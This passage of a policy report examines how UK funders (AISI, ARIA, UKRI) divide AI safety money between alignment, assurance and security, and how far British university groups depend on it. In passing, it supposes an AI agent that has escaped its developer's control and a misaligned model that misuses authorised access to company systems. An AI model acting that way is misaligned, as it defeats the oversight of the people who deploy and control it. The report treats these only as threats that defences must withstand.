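Kyle dropped work on bias and freedom of speech, and assigned bias to other parts of his department, including those working on assurance. Much of the criticism was about this change. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, feared that a range of harms to people would go unaddressed. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade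 of ethical considerations". Neither asked for more alignment research. The American research group AI Now objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its argument, that frontier models bring their own cyber vulnerabilities into national security, is a reason to study the models' security more closely.

Ministers have also used the argument about adoption to support alignment research, which weakens it as evidence that the money favours assurance. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, Narayan said in the UK government's announcement that trust was "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and that alignment research "tackles this head-on". A minister who wants faster adoption can therefore justify either kind of research. The argument may still favour assurance in practice, since the results of assurance research reach customers sooner.

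Comparing sums of money also exaggerates the gap in attention. The Alignment Project funds 60 projects with £27m, while the eight cybersecurity projects cost £22m, partly because they need far more computing than theoretical research does.

### Who was there to apply?

A funder can end up with a lopsided portfolio without preferring one subject. British computer science departments had strong groups in verification, programming languages and category theory long before alignment became an established field. If UKRI asks for proposals on trustworthy AI and most of the good ones come from researchers who prove properties of software, it will fund a lot of verification research.

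The list of winners suggests that this happened. Radu Calinescu at York led a TAS node, then a Responsible AI UK project, then one of ARIA's theory projects, all on verifying systems under uncertainty. Other leaders of ARIA's theory projects work on types, logic and the semantics of probabilistic programs, which are established subjects in British departments. ARIA gave applicants to that call less than seven weeks, which is too short to learn category theory, so the money could only go to people who already had the skills.

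Researchers in these groups welcomed the programme. When ARIA backed their project on business processes, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker told the University of Oxford (2025) that ARIA was "creating space to explore rigorous, formal approaches to AI". They are well placed to judge the research, but they also benefit from the choice of subject, as alignment researchers would have from the opposite choice.

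Existing research strengths explain UKRI's portfolio better than ARIA's. UKRI left much of the choice to applicants, and in the doctoral competition its assessors chose safety bids at least as often as other bids. There is no sign that they rejected many proposals for alignment centres. ARIA chose mathematical proof before it knew who would apply, and later chose cybersecurity because of what it expected AI companies and attackers to do. Both choices were deliberate, even if the supply of British talent made the first easier to carry out. AISI's preference for alignment was also deliberate.

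AISI's approach also shows that a funder can widen the field. By rewriting alignment problems as questions for existing disciplines, it attracted more than 800 applications. Verification researchers, for example, could apply even if they had never described their work as alignment. The number of British applications to the Alignment Project and the number of alignment proposals EPSRC has rejected would help to show how many such researchers work in Britain. If both numbers were small, the shortage would be more of researchers than of money.

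Doctoral training could make the present balance last. The centres at King's and York mostly train students in assurance, and the Alignment Project can't fund a whole PhD. A funder that opens a general call for AI safety research in 2030 will probably receive many proposals from people trained in assurance, and may conclude that assurance is what British universities are good at.

### Is assurance or resilience the better investment?

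Even a deliberate preference for assurance and security might be right, partly because Britain can use the results without waiting for anyone else. If a British team verifies the software that connects two parts of a water system, a water company can install it. A better way to train honest models, by contrast, matters only if the companies that train frontier models adopt it, and most of those are American or Chinese.

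Defences also work against more than one threat. A login program with no exploitable flaws keeps out a criminal, a hostile state and an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, so its owner does not need to know which is most likely. Dalrymple has argued that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable may not arrive in time, and that limiting the damage is the next best option. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, compares the task to the effort in the late 1990s to repair computers before the year 2000, and discusses whether AI-assisted proof is ready for work on that scale.

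The comparison with the millennium bug also shows the limits of the idea, because engineers working on advanced AI don't know what will go wrong or when, as those preparing for 2000 did. ARIA estimates that most of the cost of cyberattacks would remain even if every project succeeded. And a misaligned model that a company has chosen to use already has authorised access to the company's systems.

Systemic safety could do more about this last problem. A hospital that can treat patients for two days without its computers is better off whether they fail because of an attack, a bug or a model pursuing the wrong aim. Yet systemic safety is the smallest category in the count, at £6m. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists AISI's seed grants among the first funding commitments for resilience, and notes that all such spending remains small beside investment in AI itself. Private investment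 in generative AI alone was $33.9bn in 2024. Anyone who defends the present balance on grounds of resilience should therefore want more money for the Systemic Safety Grants.

The different kinds of research also need different amounts of money. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked 53 specialists about priorities in AI reliability and security, advises funders with less than $10m to start with tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight and testbeds for groups of AI agents. It recommends larger, co-ordinated programmes for cyber and infrastructure security, which the respondents thought critical but hard to advance with small grants. On that advice, ARIA was right to spend heavily once it had chosen cybersecurity, and it could be sensible for a portfolio to put more money into security than into oversight.

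Alignment has a stronger claim to the next grant, though. Another £10m would increase the alignment total by 37% but the combined total for assurance and security by only 6%. If funders tend to support the best proposals first, the extra money would probably fund better ideas in the smaller field, provided that enough capable people work in it. AISI has some evidence that they do. It turned down 41 teams that its own researchers had shortlisted, and funding them at the average award would have cost about £18m. Some of the proposals must have been weak and many came from abroad, so British universities could not have used all of that money, but a funder that wanted to support more alignment research in 2026 would already have had applicants.

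## How far British university groups depend on this money

A university group depends on UKRI, ARIA or AISI only if it would lose staff or give up a line of research without their money. AISI turned down alignment teams that its own researchers had shortlisted, but a good team that misses one grant may find money elsewhere.

Three kinds of record can help show how far a group depends on this money: the sources of its income, the grants that pay its researchers and the funders its papers acknowledge. These can give very different figures. Suppose a group receives £600,000 a year in grants, of which £200,000, or 33%, comes from ARIA. If the other grants mostly buy equipment and support PhD students, ARIA may be paying two of the three postdocs, or 67%. If at least one of those two works on nine of the group's ten papers, 90% of the papers will acknowledge ARIA.

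The share of posts is the most useful of these figures, because a group that loses two of its three postdocs can't carry on as before. It is also the hardest to find, because universities announce grants but rarely publish which grant pays which researcher. Freedom of information law covers universities, so anyone could request this information.

Even a full list of posts would not show whether another funder would have paid for the same work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants to the Challenge Fund had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". But applicants have a strong incentive to claim this, so winning a grant is weak evidence of dependence.

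### Several funders on one paper

Paper acknowledgements show that some researchers draw on several funders at once. *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026) was funded through a Safeguarded AI grant from ARIA, a Royal Society fellowship, seed money from the Alan Turing Institute and support from the US Air Force. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) had funding from ARIA and grants from the European Research Council (ERC) and the US National Science Foundation.

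Christian Schroeder de Witt, an Oxford researcher who contributed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), had six sources of support. Two were British public grants, one of them a UKRI Turing AI Fellowship. The other four were OpenAI, the Swiss defence body Armasuisse, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Futures.

Acknowledgements usually do not give amounts, so a funder that paid for a conference ticket can appear beside one that paid three salaries. These examples also do not show how many British safety papers had no support from UKRI, ARIA or AISI. Funding histories take longer to compile but are more informative. The table lists the main awards to five groups.

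| Group | Public awards before 2023 | Public awards since 2023 | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, probabilistic programming | Royal Society fellowship | ARIA, £682,000 | ERC grant, 2020–25 |
| Oxford and Birmingham, certificates | Unclear | EPSRC; ARIA, £234,000 at Oxford and two projects at Birmingham | Unclear |
| York, safety assurance | Part of a £35m building; TAS node, £3m, shared | Doctoral centre, about £10m; RAi UK and ARIA projects | Charity, £10m from 2018 and probably more since |
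| Southampton, trustworthy AI | TAS hub, £12m, shared | RAi UK, £35m, shared | Unclear |
| Cambridge, deep learning and alignment | Unclear | Unclear | Philanthropy, $450,000 |

"Unclear" does not mean zero. Grants to individual academics are scattered across many databases, and companies often do not publish theirs at all.

### Oxford and York had other funders first

Sam Staton's group at Oxford came to AI safety from the theory of programming languages. Staton was a Royal Society University Research Fellow and already had an ERC grant, according to BCS, the professional body for computing. The University of Oxford's *BLaSt* gives the grant's dates as October 2020 to September 2025 and describes plans to employ three postdocs and support two PhD students. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists three goals for the grant, none of them about AI safety: better programming languages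 for statistics, new methods of inference and new foundations for probability.

ARIA made its award in 2024. The University of Oxford first reported it as £480,000, then corrected the figure to £682,000 in January 2025. An Oxford postdoc costs roughly £115,000 to £142,000 a year at full economic cost, so £682,000 would pay for five or six years of a postdoc's time. The ERC grant could have paid for up to 15 years. If ARIA's money lasts three years, it can support about two postdocs at a time, compared with three under the ERC grant.

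The day after the ERC grant ended, Staton began a one-year project whose title ends "for safer AI", according to the University of Oxford's *SynthStats*. Oxford does not name the funder. Staton also has a project on quantum programming, listed in Oxford's *Sam Staton*. The group would therefore probably survive without ARIA, though it might have fewer postdocs and might not work on AI safety.

York's safety researchers were working in the field long before ARIA existed. In 2017 the University of York announced a £12m programme on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, led by the safety engineer John McDermid. According to the university's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, it ran from 2018 to 2023 and funded 26 demonstration projects around the world, so not all the money stayed in York. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely* puts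 the foundation's investment at £10m. The other £2m presumably came from the university, the only other funder.

When the programme ended, the partnership continued as a new centre directed by McDermid. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* also describes this as a £10m partnership. This is probably new money, but the foundation's account does not separate the two periods, so the figure may include some of the original investment.

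Public money has still been important to York. The UK Research Partnership Investment Fund, a public scheme, helped fund the university's £35m facility for testing autonomous systems. The doctoral centre UKRI funds is worth nearly as much as the charity's original £10m. If UKRI stopped funding the centre, York would lose most of its future safety PhD students but would probably keep many of their senior supervisors.

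### Southampton and the certificate researchers

Southampton's work on trustworthy AI depends much more on one funder. UKRI has paid for a large consortium led by Gopal Ramchurn since September 2020, first TAS and then RAi UK, and its current funding commitment runs until March 2028.

RAi UK passes much of its grant on to projects at other universities, so Southampton does not keep most of this money. But Southampton could hardly run a national consortium without a grant of this kind. Jobs in RAi UK's central operations team are also more at risk if the funding ends than those of the university's permanently employed professors.

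Other Southampton researchers have won money from ARIA and AISI. Ekaterina Komendantskaya co-leads one of ARIA's theory projects, and Shoaib Ehsan led a Systemic Safety project. The university therefore has more than one public funder, which protects it if one scheme closes, but less if ministers lose interest in AI safety.

A research group can depend on public money without any one scheme setting its direction, as the work of Alessandro Abate at Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham shows. Giacobbe's page, *Mirco Giacobbe*, lists a joint paper with Abate in every year from 2020 to 2023, all on using neural networks to help prove that systems behave properly. This line of research was at least four years old when ARIA started funding it.

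These groups' more recent work has few visible sources of support besides UKRI and ARIA. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges funding only from EPSRC and ARIA. The EPSRC grant appears to be the one for UKRI's Oxford-led hub on the mathematics of AI, and ARIA's funding came through two projects.

The paper makes it easier to find the danger scores that certify a controller. In reinforcement learning, software trains a controller with rewards and estimates V(s), the total future reward the controller can expect from each state s. Each step into the future reduces the value of a reward by a factor γ, a number slightly below 1. Abate and colleagues proved that, with the right choice of rewards and under certain conditions,

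W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is a valid danger score for a controller that is certain to meet its requirement. The first term is the greatest total reward possible, so W(s) is the amount by which a state falls short of it. The team tested the idea on a grid of 400 squares and obtained valid certificates for all eight requirements it tried. It has not yet tested the method on systems too large for exact calculation.

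ARIA's £234,000 for Abate's Oxford project would pay for at most about two years of a postdoc's time at full cost. Without it, Abate and Giacobbe would very likely have kept working together, but more slowly. Birmingham could lose more, because ARIA has raised one of its grants there to £1.5m. If that grant is Giacobbe's, it could pay for a decade or more of postdocs' time.

### A Cambridge group that relied on philanthropy

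Philanthropists were early supporters of David Krueger's group at Cambridge, which worked on deep learning and alignment. In February 2021 the group received $200,000 for computing from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on catastrophic risks. According to the grant record, *David Krueger*, the group had fewer than two graphics processors per member, and none of the latest type. The funder also hoped that a professor with a laboratory would train a steady supply of safety researchers.

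Two months later Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 over four years, according to its grant description as quoted by Longterm Wiki. Both grants came before the government built the AIRR, which could have helped with the shortage of processors. They also came before ARIA or AISI made any grants, so British safety funding can't have started the group.

Krueger joined the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and later became a research director at AISI. CIFAR's *David Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, with a chair under Canada's national AI strategy from 2025. The Open Philanthropy grant was due to end at about the same time, but there is no evidence that this caused his move. There is no public account of what happened to the Cambridge students and postdocs.

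This is only one case, and the group is small, but it shows that a British university can lose an established alignment researcher to a country whose government offers a long-term post. AISI's grants for projects of six months or a year give an academic little reason to turn down a chair.

### Newcomers to AI safety

Of the five groups, Staton's is the most clearly new to AI safety. The Southampton group had studied trust in autonomous systems since at least 2020, and the other three had worked on safety or closely related proofs before ARIA and AISI offered grants.

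AISI's Systemic Safety Grants brought in more newcomers, as AISI had intended. Ruth Chang had spent much of her career studying hard choices in human life before she and Nick Hawes won a grant to apply the idea to AI. Chang could continue her philosophical work without AISI's money, but the AI project probably needed funding from some source because it required people who could turn the theory into working software.

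A department that is new to AI safety can lose an ARIA grant and keep all its laboratories open, yet lose all its safety research because the researchers return to their previous work. This would be hard to see from outside, because the same people would still be publishing in the same journals, but without the word "safety" in their papers' titles.

That word is also weak evidence of a real change of direction, because a theorist who has worked on probability for ten years can add "towards safe AI" to a project title and do much the same mathematics. Better evidence about ARIA's newcomers will come after Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027, when there may be less money for work with that label.

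### What happens when an award closes

Established groups have often replaced one large award with another. York's charity-funded programme led to a new centre, Southampton went from TAS to RAi UK, and Staton had a new project the day after the previous one ended. None of these groups has publicly reported that the end of a safety award led to redundancies or a spinout company.

This record is too favourable, though. Universities publicise new grants but seldom mention postdocs who left because there was no new grant. Senior academics with permanent jobs also run the large consortia, and they have the time and contacts to prepare the next bid.

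Nobuko Yoshida's work at Oxford is a better test of dependence because it involved two smaller ARIA awards. The theory award of £85,000 was enough for seven to nine months of a postdoc's time at full cost, and ARIA now lists the project as closed. Yoshida and Dave Parker also led one of ARIA's nine application trials, on which Oxford named two research staff, Adrián Puerto Aubel and Joseph Paulus. The trial was due to finish by the end of March 2026, by which time ARIA had cancelled the second phase. Neither Oxford nor ARIA appears to have published whether the two researchers found other funding, moved to a company or left research. That information would be better evidence of dependence than the size of either award.

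Three other theory projects at British universities have closed, two at UCL and one at Edinburgh. ARIA gives no reasons and does not report what happened to the staff. The effects of AISI's decision not to run another Alignment Project in 2026 are even harder to trace, because there is no closed award to look up for a team that never received a grant, and the people it would have hired took other jobs.

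ARIA's cybersecurity projects must finish by the end of November 2027, Safeguarded AI closes in December and RAi UK's grant ends on 31 March 2028. A verification researcher who loses an ARIA post that winter may be competing for jobs with people leaving RAi UK. York and Southampton both have researchers in ARIA's theory work and in RAi UK. If the universities have no replacement grants by mid-2027, staff on fixed-term contracts will start to leave before the money runs out.

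### Does AISI take researchers from the universities it funds?

AISI has recruited senior academics from the start. Yarin Gal of Oxford became the taskforce's first research director in September 2023, when it was 11 weeks old, BusinessCloud reported. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as a research director to lead work on AI's effects on society. By then the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers and planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

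The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now has more than 100 technical staff, and says they include senior people from Oxford, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Systemic Safety Grants could have paid for about 40 years of postdocs' time in total, less than half the technical staff time AISI uses each year. The Alignment Project pays for far more researchers than those grants did, but nobody has published how many of them work in Britain.

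The UK AI Security Institute can offer things that a university department can't. According to its *Careers*, staff get access to frontier models before release, plenty of computing power and chances to publish and work with outside researchers. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary. This would be attractive to a postdoc on a one-year contract who wants to study frontier models, even if the salary were no higher.

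A job at AISI does not necessarily take an academic away from a university permanently. The institute allows secondments and consulting contracts, so some people can keep a university post while they work there. Senior staff also leave, and Gal has already left the job of research director. Not all of those who leave go to British universities. Krueger went to Canada, and Geoffrey Irving, who had come from Google DeepMind, went to a non-profit in California.

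AISI may also have kept people in public research who would otherwise have gone to an AI company. If a postdoc was going to leave Oxford for Google DeepMind anyway, Oxford lost nothing when AISI hired them instead. Universities lose most when AISI hires a researcher who would have stayed, particularly one with an AISI grant, because the institute is then paying for a project and hiring away the person who could do it.

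No public evidence shows how often that happens. The named cases are a handful of professors, so they reveal little about the junior researchers who do most of the experiments. The pressure may have eased for now, since AISI's main careers page listed no open technical roles in November 2026, although a separate jobs page has advertised at least one. AISI could answer most of the question by publishing how many of its technical staff came directly from British universities, how many had worked on its grants and where they went when they left.
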